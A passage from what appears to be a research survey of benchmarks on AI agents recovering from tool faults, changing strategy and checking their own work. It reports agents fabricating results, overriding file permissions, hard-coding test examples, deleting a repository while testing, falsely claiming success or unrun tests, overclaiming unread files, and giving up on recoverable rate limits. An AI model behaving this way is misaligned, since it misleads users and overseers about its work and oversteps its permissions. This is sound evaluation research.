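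They also report that agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. This doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication, because the count includes only calls that visibly failed. A call that returns partial data appears to succeed, so all the partial-data runs fall into the low-retry group. When access was denied outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

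Results on the permission tasks depend on whether the agent can change a file's permissions. The main experiment blocked such changes. Without this block, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama model's rose only from zero to 4.2%. If the agent can change permissions, the designer has to state in the task whether it is allowed to, because in many workplaces an agent that overrides a file permission has broken a rule.

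### When advice helps and when there is nothing left to fix

One remedy for poor recovery is to tell agents what to do when an action fails. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested this in a private installation of GitLab, a platform where software teams keep their code and track problems as "issues". The agent had to read some files, look at the existing issues, create a new one, write a report, verify the result and return a short structured answer. The prompt supplied the exact wording of the issue and report, so the agent only had to carry out the steps. The faults included rate limits of one and five seconds, a burst of server errors, and a permission that disappeared partway through.

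The checker inspected GitLab directly and counted the end state as correct if the new issue and report were right and everything else was intact. Full success also required the agent to complete the reading and verification and give a valid final answer. Of 1,879 runs with known results, 318 had a correct end state but fell short of full success. In one group of 32 runs without a fault, GPT-4.1 always reached the correct end state but achieved full success in only 17. Counting such runs as failures to recover would attribute to the fault shortcomings that also occur without one.

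When an agent tried to finish too early, the harness gave it another turn, with either a neutral message or advice. The advice listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any remained blocked. Compared with the neutral message, the advice lowered the full success rate by 8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, made no difference for GPT-4.1 mini, and raised it by 1.06 points for GPT-4.1. The last two results are inconclusive because some runs are missing.

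In 20 pairs of runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message and failed with the advice. All 20 involved rate limits that would have cleared within seconds. With the advice, the agent made no further tool calls and reported that the rate limit had stopped it. The instruction about blocked steps may well be the cause, though Gupta notes that another part of the message could be. The evidence is thin because the comparison used only nine closely related tasks. But in a separate experiment with the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the same kind of advice turned 17 successes into failures and no failures into successes, all during bursts of server errors.

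Gupta later revised the advice and added information about which actions had already gone through. GPT-4o mini then reached the correct end state in 82 of 96 runs, up from 72 with the neutral message. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could not improve because, with the neutral message, they had already completed every recoverable case whose outcome was known.

A recovery task with an explicit error and a short wait therefore reveals little about the best current models, although it can still expose weaknesses in smaller ones. Even a weak model may pass a simple timeout task if the harness retries failed calls automatically, in which case the task tests the harness rather than the model. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reran agents with one recorded tool response changed and the rest kept the same. Adding an automatic retry to the weakest agent raised its passes on timeout tasks from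 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but the retry did not help when the tool returned out-of-date data.

Simple recovery also seems to be trainable. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained small models on more than 50,000 examples of tool failures and repairs. At test time, they also showed the model how to handle whichever of 55 known failures was most similar to the one it faced. The share of failures that one Gemma model recovered from rose from about 24% to 61% with training alone, and to 90% with the test-time help as well. GPT-5 wrote the repairs, simulated the tools and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect learning to recover in the way GPT-5 expects.

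A harder fault isn't always a better test for strong models. In Li's experiment, some faults made the network deliver a request twice without any error. The six strongest models each duplicated the action in 74% or 75% of these runs, because many of the services offered no way to prevent it. Delayed writes separated the models much better. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them and Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. With delayed writes, the agent could still respond correctly by reusing a key where one existed, or by waiting and asking the operator.

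Recovery tasks also remain hard when the agent has to work out what went wrong. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents responded to a failure by retrying the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Most failures turned into successes when the researchers briefly told the agent what was wrong with its tools. The agents could usually carry out the right recovery once they knew what it was.

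### Errors the agent makes itself

These experiments all break something outside the agent, but agents also make many mistakes when their tools work. In *When to Intervene?* (October 2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked possible errors, and three researchers checked every one. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents fixed 725 (52%) without help.

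In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and got back to the airline's search page three steps after that. Most recoveries were faster. The median was two steps on desktop and browser tasks and three on a separate set of web tasks, but the slowest recovery took 78. Agents fixed 54.8% of their errors on the desktop and browser tasks and 32.8% on the separate web tasks. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error and carried on until the problem went away.

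Recovery here means that the agent fixed the individual error, not that it completed the task. Duan and colleagues' 52% is therefore not comparable with the 45.6% of correct answers in RetryRealistic, where the agent had to reach the final result. When agents fixed all their errors, they completed 60.0% of tasks. When they fixed only some, they completed 18.0%, which is no better than the 20.6% when they fixed none.

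Natural errors also make models harder to compare, because each model makes different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9% of its 343 errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% of its 588. The gap persists when both models work on the same tasks, but one model's errors may still be easier to fix. An injected fault avoids this problem because every agent that encounters it faces the same obstacle, and a run without the fault shows what would have happened otherwise.

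After agents recovered from one error, they fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from the first recovery. The same selection problem could also explain the gap, since an agent that fixes one error of a given type may have been likely to fix the next one anyway.

Injected faults don't resemble many of the ways agents really fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their origins. In 42% of cases the agent had enough information but still made a wrong decision, and in 26% it made something up, such as a check it had never carried out. RetryRealistic shows that a broken tool can also provoke fabrication, but a broken tool doesn't test the decisions an agent makes when its tools have worked. Most injection experiments also add one fault at a time,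 whereas in 34 of the 95 failed runs a second, unrelated error contributed to the failure.

An agent that reasons its way into a mistake must also reject its own reasoning to recover. Gurram's swapped-argument experiment, which changed a request about London to one about Manchester, comes closer to this than a timeout does because the wrong call appears to be the agent's own. But the agent had chosen the right city, so it only had to notice the odd result, not change its mind.

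## Making the agent change its strategy

An agent changes its strategy when it gives up the route it was following and tries another that doesn't depend on the part that failed. Suppose `lookup_order` stops working for good. The shop also has `find_customer`, which takes an email address, and `list_shipments`, which gives the dates of everything the shop has sent that customer. Several kinds of behaviour can look like a change of strategy:

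| Behaviour | What the agent does | Does it change strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Calls `lookup_order` with 4417 again | No |
| Reworded argument | Calls `lookup_order` with "#4417" | No, because it still relies on the broken tool |
| Lucky substitution | Happens to start with `find_customer` and never meets the fault | No, because it had nothing to respond to |
| New route | Meets the fault, then finds the customer and lists the shipments | Yes |

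Code that looks only for a call it hasn't seen before would count the reworded argument as a new strategy.

To make an agent change its strategy, a designer provides at least two valid routes, permanently blocks the one the agent chooses and keeps another open. The block must depend on the agent's choice, because if the designer always disables `lookup_order`, an agent that prefers `find_customer` passes without changing its strategy.

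*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has 300 cases in which a critical tool returns an error and an alternative tool becomes available. It scores only the agent's next action, so it shows whether the agent picks a sensible replacement but not whether it can finish the task with it.

### Finding another route

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) is an early benchmark of this kind, with 830 questions and 4,450 functions. Wang and colleagues started from an existing collection of questions paired with database queries, and kept those whose query contains another query. For a question such as "Which employees earn more than the average?", the agent can call one function that runs the whole query, or get the average from one function and pass it to another. The two solutions share no functions, so disabling one leaves the other intact.

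The agent searches for functions by describing what it needs. When it first calls one that would solve the problem, the environment can disable that function and return a message that the function is unavailable and that the agent should try a different one. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1%, and GPT-4o's from 60.5% to 38.4%. All five models in the main test lost between 36% and 45% of their original accuracy. These models are now old, but the design is still useful because the failure is clearly reported, the advice is explicit and a solution always exists.

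An agent may be willing to abandon a broken route but fail to find another, so the drop doesn't only measure willingness to change course. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 just three functions, including all the ones it needed, the fault lowered its accuracy only slightly. When they added 81 distracting functions, its accuracy under faults fell below 40%.

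Newer models often fail even after finding a useful tool. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 shopping tasks that draw on 1,665 tools, and each task needs at least five different tool calls. The benchmark blocks tools on some of the valid routes but always leaves at least one route open. In failed runs with blocked tools, 71.1% of the calls that made no progress came after the agent had already found a tool that could move it forward. Agents tended to use tools from their most recent searches, even when an earlier search had returned a more useful one.

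Success also depended on the length of the remaining route. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% with one route left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Wang and colleagues found no effect of route length, though their problems take at most three steps. A task that leaves only a long detour therefore tests long-range planning as well as the decision to change course, so designers should compare the result with a task of the same length with nothing blocked.

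Agents may also acknowledge an error without giving up the plan behind it. After a loud failure, the agents in *PlanBench-XL* never passed the error message to another tool as if it were data, but they sometimes kept searching for tools that would use the missing result. Reminding agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer raised most models' accuracy by less than five points. In 80.6% of its failed runs with blocks, GPT-5.4 ended by saying that it couldn't determine the answer, although it had been told in its prompt that every task was solvable.

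### ToolMaze

The most detailed test of strategy change is ToolMaze, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built to separate systematic replanning from trial and error. It has 400 tasks using 270 simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel and controlling household devices. Each task is a graph of tool calls, where an arrow from one call to another means that the later call needs the earlier one's output. The tasks come in four levels of 100:

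| Level | Structure | Valid routes per task, on average | Average length in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One chain with no alternative | 1 | 5.3 |
| C2 | Another tool, or a short series of tools, can do the work of one tool | 2 | 5.8 |
| C3 | A different series of tools can replace a whole series | 2 | 6.7 |
| C4 | Several C2 and C3 choices in one task | 6 | 11.0 |

Zhu and colleagues count two recovery routes per task in C3, the same as in C2, although they describe C3 as offering a combinatorial space of routes. C3 is harder because the agent has to replace several connected steps at once.

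Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four types of fault: loud and transient, loud and permanent, quiet and transient, and quiet and permanent. The loud faults are error codes such as "service temporarily unavailable" and "tool permanently removed". The quiet faults are results that anyone could recognise as wrong without looking anything up, such as a negative price, or Tokyo's weather when the agent asked for Beijing's. The quiet faults should therefore be easier to notice than the plausible wrong values in Kraishan's experiment.

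Zhu and colleagues assign a fault to a group of interchangeable tools rather than to a single tool. Whichever tool in the group the agent calls first fails, and the others then work normally, so the agent can't avoid the fault by starting with a different one. They also list every valid route before they write the task's instructions. They record which tools or series of tools can replace each other, generate every combination and permissible order, and remove the ones with unnecessary steps. The list is complete only if they have recorded every substitution the tools allow.

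From this list they can calculate the fewest calls an agent needs after meeting a fault, which they use in one of their three measures:

- Success rate is the share of all runs that complete the task. For C1 tasks with a permanent fault, success means stopping and reporting the problem.
- Recovery rate is the share of exposed runs in which the agent carries out a valid recovery, by retrying, taking another route or stopping when no route is left. The agent can recover and still fail the task later.
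- Recovery cost measures wasted calls. Let c be the number of calls from the first faulty result to the end, and c* the smallest number possible. The cost of a successful exposed run is 1 − c*/max(c, c*), and the cost of a failed one is 1.

For example, an agent that needs four calls and makes eight has a recovery cost of 0.5. But Zhu and colleagues average the cost over all runs and count unexposed runs as zero, which rewards agents that never reach the fault. Under quiet, permanent faults, Qwen3.5-397B had a lower average cost than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.69 against 0.92), although it succeeded less often (2.3% against 6.0%). Judging by these figures, Qwen never reached the fault in about 29% of those runs. The averaging also affects the benchmark's overall score, which ranks Qwen above Claude under the standard prompt even though Claude completed far more tasks, both with and without faults.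 The success and recovery rates are safer to use than the overall score.

The next table gives success rates for four models. In the faulted columns, the number before the arrow is for the standard prompt and the number after it is for a prompt that warns of tool failures.

| Model | Clean | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Quiet, transient | Quiet, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0 → 75.5% | 27.0 → 39.5% | 5.8 → 27.8% | 6.0 → 25.3% |
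| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0 → 66.3% | 32.5 → 37.0% | 8.0 → 14.8% | 8.5 → 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8 → 65.3% | 30.0 → 42.5% | 6.8 → 43.3% | 9.0 → 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0 → 71.3% | 34.8 → 46.8% | 12.0 → 25.5% | 9.8 → 19.8% |

Without the warning, agents failed nearly every run with quiet faults. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 16.8% on transient faults and 14.0% on permanent ones. These scores are a weak measure of strategy change, because an agent that accepts a negative price has no reason to look for another route. Loud, permanent faults are a better test of whether an agent changes its strategy.

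Under those faults, success rates depended on how much of the plan the agent had to replace. On C2 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell only from 74% to 68%, and GLM-5.1's from 77% to 67%. On C3 tasks, DeepSeek fell from 74% to 38% and GLM from 79% to 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped substantially on both, from 81% to 55% on C2 and from 79% to 23% on C3. Agents that can swap one tool for another may still be poor at building a new sequence, so a benchmark with only single-tool substitutes would overstate their ability to change strategy.

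### What a warning changes

An agent that succeeds only when warned can handle the fault but doesn't do so by default. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score under quiet faults, for example, rose from about 6% to more than 25% with a warning. The higher score matters to a developer who can change the prompt, and the lower one to someone who uses the agent as it comes. Even the score with a warning may understate the agent's ability, because a different instruction might work better.

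Besides mentioning that tools can fail, the warning in ToolMaze tells the agent to consider whether each result is coherent and to stop and report the problem if no approach works. It also says that different combinations of tools may do the same job. The standard prompt has none of this guidance and requires the agent to complete every part of the task. An agent following it could therefore reasonably keep going on a C1 task with a permanent fault, and the checker would fail it for doing so.

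The table separates the C1 tasks from the rest to show how much of the improvement came from stopping. It covers only loud, permanent faults, and the right-hand column averages the success rates for C2, C3 and C4.

| Model | No second route (agent should stop) | Second route open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 → 21% | 34 → 46% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3 → 16% | 42 → 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 → 60% | 37 → 37% |
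| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 → 39% | 45 → 49% |

Gemini improved overall under these faults only because it got better at stopping when it should, and it got no better at taking another route. Claude was the only one of the four models that improved substantially when a second route was open. The changes for GLM and DeepSeek are hard to distinguish from noise, since repeated sets of clean runs with the same model differ by as much as 3.5 points.

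The warning helped more with quiet faults, where it did affect rerouting. It raised Gemini's success on tasks with a second route and a permanent quiet fault from about 10% to 27%. Kraishan's instruction to check each result had no such effect on detection, but the two experiments differ in their models, their prompts and how obvious the wrong values were. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in faulted runs, so their results don't show whether it also makes agents reject good data or abandon routes that work.

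### Does recovery improve with scale?

Zhu and colleagues argue that bigger models alone will not solve the problem. They plotted the scores of six open-weight models against the logarithm of model size and fitted straight lines. With each tenfold increase in size, success on clean tasks rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points, a rate of improvement 3.66 times slower.

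Six models from four developers are weak evidence for such a precise ratio, because the models differ in much more than size. Two of them are Qwen3.5 models that differ about elevenfold in size, yet they had clean success rates of 41.5% and 42.0% and nearly identical average recovery rates. The slopes must therefore come largely from differences between model families.

A comparison within one model family gives a smaller gap. In *DynaWeave*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran ToolMaze on Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, clean success rose from 42.5% to 64.8%, and the recovery rate rose from 19.0% to 29.8%. Recovery gained about half as many percentage points as clean success, but because it started lower, both grew by 50–60%. The two sets of experiments probably also differ in their set-up, because this 9-billion-parameter model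 completed many more clean tasks than the 397-billion-parameter model did for Zhu and colleagues.

Without the warning, the same small model also matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's average success rate of 26.4% across the four kinds of fault, but Gemini reached 46.3% with it. A strong model that doesn't question its tools can look no better than a weak one when it isn't warned, so a study of how recovery changes with scale should test both prompts. The evidence does support the more modest claim that, in these experiments, recovery did not rise by as many percentage points as clean success.

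### Finding the error and revising the plan

An agent may know what went wrong and still not revise its plan well. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests this with 10,626 partly completed tasks. The agent sees a plan, in the form of a graph of tool calls, and the results so far. Each task already contains a problem, such as a missing dependency, an invalid argument or a timeout, and the agent has to explain it and produce a new graph. At the easier level, the error is in the latest round, while at the harder level, errors have accumulated or spread over several rounds.

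A judge model scores the explanation on five criteria, including whether it finds the root cause and the later steps affected by it. The revised plan also has five criteria. For four of them, the judge assesses whether the agent changed only what was necessary, repaired everything connected to the error, kept to the original goal and added only useful steps. The fifth is the score from running the new plan, S × min(1, G/T), where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, G is the smallest number of rounds needed and T is the number the agent took.

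All 17 model configurations scored higher for diagnosis than for revision at both difficulty levels. On the easier level, GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 out of 100 for diagnosis and 41.2 for revision. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall average, scored 78.9 and 55.2.

Between 88.8% and 94.8% of the revised plans still led to success when they ran, depending on the model and level, but often with redundant calls and further errors along the way. If a task allows enough extra steps, an agent can succeed with a poor revision, and only the trajectory will show how poor it was. The designer can make the revision matter for success by limiting the number of calls or penalising wasted actions.

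The gap between the diagnosis and revision scores also depends on how strict the criteria are, since naming a root cause and making a minimal change are different tasks. Like the judge, human graders scored revision lower than diagnosis, at least on the criteria that both scored. In samples of 400 for each criterion, the human scores averaged about 0.52 out of 1 for diagnosis and 0.40 for revision. The lowest, 0.24, was for repairing everything connected to the error, so agents that fix the visible fault often seem to leave its consequences in place.

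### When the task changes

Agents may also have to change strategy when all their tools work. An order can ship a minute after the agent reads that it hasn't shipped, or the customer can ask for a different delivery address halfway through the conversation. The agent has to realise that its earlier information was correct but is now out of date, which it can't discover by looking for a broken tool.

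These cases differ in what the agent should change and in what the checker should accept:

| Event | What the agent should change | What the checker should accept |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` stops working | The route to the answer | The original correct answer |
| The order ships after the agent checks it | Its information and perhaps its plan | A result that fits the new situation |
| The customer gives a new address | The goal | The new address, with the other requirements unchanged |

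*DynaWeave* (Yang et al.) shows how easily a checker can misgrade an agent when the task changes. If a user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, a checker that still expects the old time will fail an agent that books the new one. Removing the time check would let the agent book any time. The designer has to change the expected time to 16:00 and keep every other check. If the meeting room becomes unavailable instead, the user hasn't agreed to a different time, so the agent should look for another room.

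One system turns existing tasks into changing ones and adjusts the checker only for events that occur in that run. An event can follow a particular action. For example, another guest may take a hotel room just after the agent has confirmed that it is free. In the strictest validation, the new checker must reject the original solution and accept an adapted one, because if it accepts both, the agent doesn't need to adapt. The new checker must also give the same results as the old one when the events are switched off.

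In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) test the event itself in a similar way. Their 227 tasks contain changes that depend on time, location or both. In one example, prices change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. Before accepting a task, the researchers have one model write a plan that assumes nothing will change, and another carry it out. They accept the task only if the event occurs when intended, alters the environment as described and makes the original plan fail.

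Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.4%, a figure that includes some tasks the agent should report as impossible. In the failed runs, Hui and colleagues found that agents acted on old information, misjudged what had changed or didn't check the result after adapting. A task that only breaks a tool and returns a clear error message tests for almost none of these failures.

In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, the environment can change during a task even if the agent does nothing. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 79.4% of the scenarios that test carrying out instructions but 55.0% of those that test adapting to changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.6% and 45.9%. The two categories contain different scenarios, so the gaps may partly reflect other differences in difficulty.

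Training on one kind of change may not improve performance on another. Yang and colleagues trained the three small Qwen models on 2,095 successful runs from their changing tasks. On CostBench, a travel-planning benchmark in which prices and available tools can change, the smallest model's completion rate rose from 3.0% to 70.3%. But on Gaia2's adaptation scenarios, the two smaller models stayed at zero and the largest rose from zero to 2.1%.

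## Making the agent check its work before finishing

An agent can finish with a wrong result even when every tool has worked. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to cancel all the unshipped items in order 4417. There are twelve, but `lookup_order` shows only ten to a page, and the agent cancels the ten it sees. Checking the whole order before finishing would reveal the other two. The agent can fail to put this right in three ways:

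| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Not checking | Cancels ten items and finishes |
| Checking badly | Reads the first page again, sees ten cancelled items and finishes |
| Reporting wrongly | Reads the second page, sees two items left and still tells the customer that all are cancelled |

All three runs can end with the same two items uncancelled and the same message to the customer, so a checker that compares only the message with the end state gives all three the same score.

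### Requiring a check or making one necessary

A designer can require a particular check, for example by telling the agent to call `lookup_order` again before it finishes. Alternatively, the designer can leave out the instruction and build the task so that an unchecked answer is likely to be wrong, as with the two-page order.

A check named in the task is easy to score, but it may measure only whether the agent follows instructions. An agent can make the required call by rereading the first page and still leave two items uncancelled, while one that saw both pages at the start and cancelled everything correctly fails if it skips the extra call. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) includes tasks that tell the agent to run a certain test file once. One agent ran it twice, with all 38 tests passing both times, and the second run counted as a violation even though the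 agent gave the user no false information. Another reported that all tests had passed when the required check had not run.

A required check also distinguishes between agents only if some of them would skip it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two coding agents ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the tool calls were readable. Agents can also run a check without acting on the result. *BackendForge* (2026) gave agents a tool that ran the hidden tests on their work and returned little more than pass or fail. On one task, an agent submitted its work after the ninth failure, although it could have continued.

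A designer can make checking necessary by using a record that may be out of date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), the agent starts with a note based on an archived record, which a newer record may have replaced. The agent sees the newer record only if it asks the archive to verify the note, and the score depends on the current record. Every record carries a status line, so the line's presence doesn't indicate whether a record is stale. If 20% of the records are stale, an agent that never checks can still pass the other 80% of tasks, so the designer should report the stale cases separately.

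Another way to make the agent check its work is to supply tests that cover only part of the requirement. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, had coding agents build other agents from written requirements. In the tasks that started from scratch, the builder could try its work on two example cases, and the checker then used six others. Eleven of the 50 builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the other cases. One had the two examples hard-coded.

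These tasks were very hard, with an average score of 11.2 across all builds, so better checking might not have been enough. When Wang and colleagues told the builder to write more cases and run its agent from start to finish, the average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on another. Neither gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

Hidden cases are fair only if they test a requirement stated in the instructions. *Relic* (2026) gives the example of a program that must read JSON and CSV files. An unfamiliar JSON file is a reasonable test, but a YAML file adds an unstated requirement.

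A designer can also grade the checks an agent writes. In *HWRE-Bench* (2026), agents write tests for a hardware design, and the benchmark runs those tests on the correct design and on versions with planted defects. The tests in the 29 failed runs on one design were usually valid but incomplete, since 26 runs missed at least one of ten hidden defects and only 4 rejected the correct design.

A poor choice of examples can also make a check too strict. In a case from *VerifierBench* (2026), an agent wrote a program to judge other agents' work, and the program passed all of the agent's own tests. It then rejected four of nine correct solutions because they omitted an optional setting. Every correct example the agent had tried included that setting.

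### Measuring how well agents check

A final score doesn't show whether an agent's checks worked, because the agent may have changed its solution several times along the way. In September 2026, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, addressed this by recovering the first complete solution from each run. They tested ten models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs of each task, and analysed the runs in three steps:

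1. Three language-model judges read the run and mark the tool call that completes the first solution. It must attempt the whole task, so that the agent could submit it, but it need not be correct.
2. The researchers replay the agent's commands up to that call in a fresh environment, then grade the result with the benchmark's official checker.
3. The judges decide whether the agent's first round of checks exposed an error, showed no error or gave no usable result. The round ends when the agent starts to repair the solution.

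In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language in which a computer checks each proof. It filled in both missing parts, but the replay showed that this first complete solution was wrong. When the agent compiled the file, Coq reported an error in the first part. The agent rewrote that part, compiled the file without errors and passed. The run therefore counts as a wrong first solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

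The table gives the main results, averaged over the ten models:

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were right | 31.93% | 12.02–49.24% |
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which a check exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |
| Right solutions that passed the agent's check | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
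| Solutions passing the agent's check that were right | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |

Agents almost always checked something, but even listing a file to confirm that it existed counted as a check. The harness's basic prompt did not tell agents to test their work, so they were not simply following an instruction. Luo and colleagues note, however, that another harness might give a different rate.

The judges counted an error as "detected" if a check's output contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first. The agent may therefore have overlooked some of the unrepaired errors, rather than trying and failing to fix them.

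The detection rates are also a poor way to rank models, because each model was checking its own mistakes and a weaker model probably makes more errors that show up as soon as a program runs. GPT-5.5 detected 49.60% of its errors, while the small Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.75%. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75.46% of the errors it detected, compared with 23.65% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The judges are another source of error. On 20 runs that people had also labelled, each judge got between 77% and 87% of the labels right. All three agreed on exactly where the first solution occurred in 74.29% of runs, and the researchers used majority votes for most of the rest. The replay was more dependable, giving a valid grade in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts.

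### What happens to 100 first solutions

To make the average rates easier to follow, the counts below apply them to 100 hypothetical first solutions. The counts exclude the few checks that gave no usable result.

| Result of the agent's check | 68 wrong solutions | 32 right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes an error | 42, of which the agent repairs 21 | 3 false alarms |
| Shows no error | 26 | 29 |

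The agent's check passes 55 solutions, and 26 of them are wrong. This is partly because the checks miss many errors and partly because most first solutions were wrong to begin with. Let *a* be the share of first solutions that are right, *c* the share of right solutions that pass, and *m* the share of wrong solutions that pass. The chance that a passing solution is right is then

*ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

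With *a* = 0.32, *c* = 0.90 and *m* = 0.39, this gives about 52%. If 80% of first solutions were right, the same checks would give about 90%. The 51.52% figure therefore depends on how often these models' first solutions to these tasks were right, as well as on the quality of their checks.

In the table, 53 solutions end up right, assuming the agent spoils none of the 32 that were right at first. The average in the actual runs was higher, at 57.34%, probably because agents later corrected some errors that their first round of checks had missed.

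Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *FeatureArc* that agents also overlook their own errors when they extend a software feature in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents don't seem to do much better when they review finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), they were right 53% of the time when asked whether an implementation was correct.

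Agents that know their work is wrong often still fail to fix it. Cuadron and Gupta also told agents when their work had failed hidden tests and gave them one chance to repair it. Depending on the model, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of these failures, or between a quarter and a half if the message named the failing test. The agents had missed these errors when they submitted the work, so the errors may have been harder to find than average.

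### Does asking for more checks help?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of getting agents to check their work. They used seven coding models on parts of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points. Each range covers the averages for the versions of a method.

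| Method | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to check at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Remind it while it works | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Send it back to check when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Have a separate model review the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The separate reviewer, or critic, gave the most consistent gains. It ran its own checks and sent the results to the agent, which then made the repairs. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the seven coding models, so the gain may have come from a second model's abilities as well as from having the work reviewed separately. Results for individual models varied a lot. One version of the initial instruction raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 8.0 points on Terminal-Bench but lowered it by 2.3 points on SWE-bench.

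The recorded runs show why more checks may not help. After a reminder, one agent confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked some word substitutions that the task did not allow. Another confirmed that a database query returned the right output but overlooked the limit on how long the query could take. On a task to translate a program from COBOL to Python, a critic found an error that the agent's own tests had missed. The critic tried a subtraction that went below zero, and the Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL program did not.

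An agent can break correct work while checking it. Qwen3.7-Max passed a task to set up a code repository that deploys websites when it was not told to verify its work. When it was told to, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, lost the deployment script and failed. The final checker therefore has to grade the environment as the agent leaves it after testing.

Extra checking also gives an agent more time and another chance to answer correctly, which could explain some of the gains. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) addresses this by giving every two-attempt method the same limits on steps and output. Researchers can then compare a second attempt used for checking with one used for something else.

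Training may improve checking more than a prompt does. Luo and colleagues had small models produce a first solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small models on the successful continuations. Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 46.44% to 63.30%, compared with 55.06% after training on the stronger model's complete runs. First solutions also became more accurate across the three models they trained, so better checking explains only part of the gain.

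### Claims that the end state contradicts

A false success can follow from any of the three failures in the cancellation task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common false success is in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. False success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks, 48% in retail and 3% in telecom.

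These rates are shares of failed runs. Since the airline agents usually succeeded, about 10% of all airline runs ended in false success. The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer could check the result independently, but telecom was the only domain with this arrangement. Advani identified the false claims by matching phrases in the agents' closing messages, and people who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

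Advani also looked at AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, where agents record success or failure in a database. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. The models were older, such as GPT-4o, and the count includes only agent designs that sometimes recorded failure.

False success doesn't show whether an agent checked its work. It accounted for 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's failures on τ²-bench, the highest share of any model. In these runs, the model tended to reason about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

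### Claims about work the agent did not do

An agent can also misreport what it did, whether or not the result is right. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026) by giving agents five tasks that required reviewing large sets of files, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within every model's context, and all the tools worked. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs.

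For each run, the researchers compared the agent's report with the files it had opened. The standard was lenient, because seeing one line that appeared in no other file counted as opening the file. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews:

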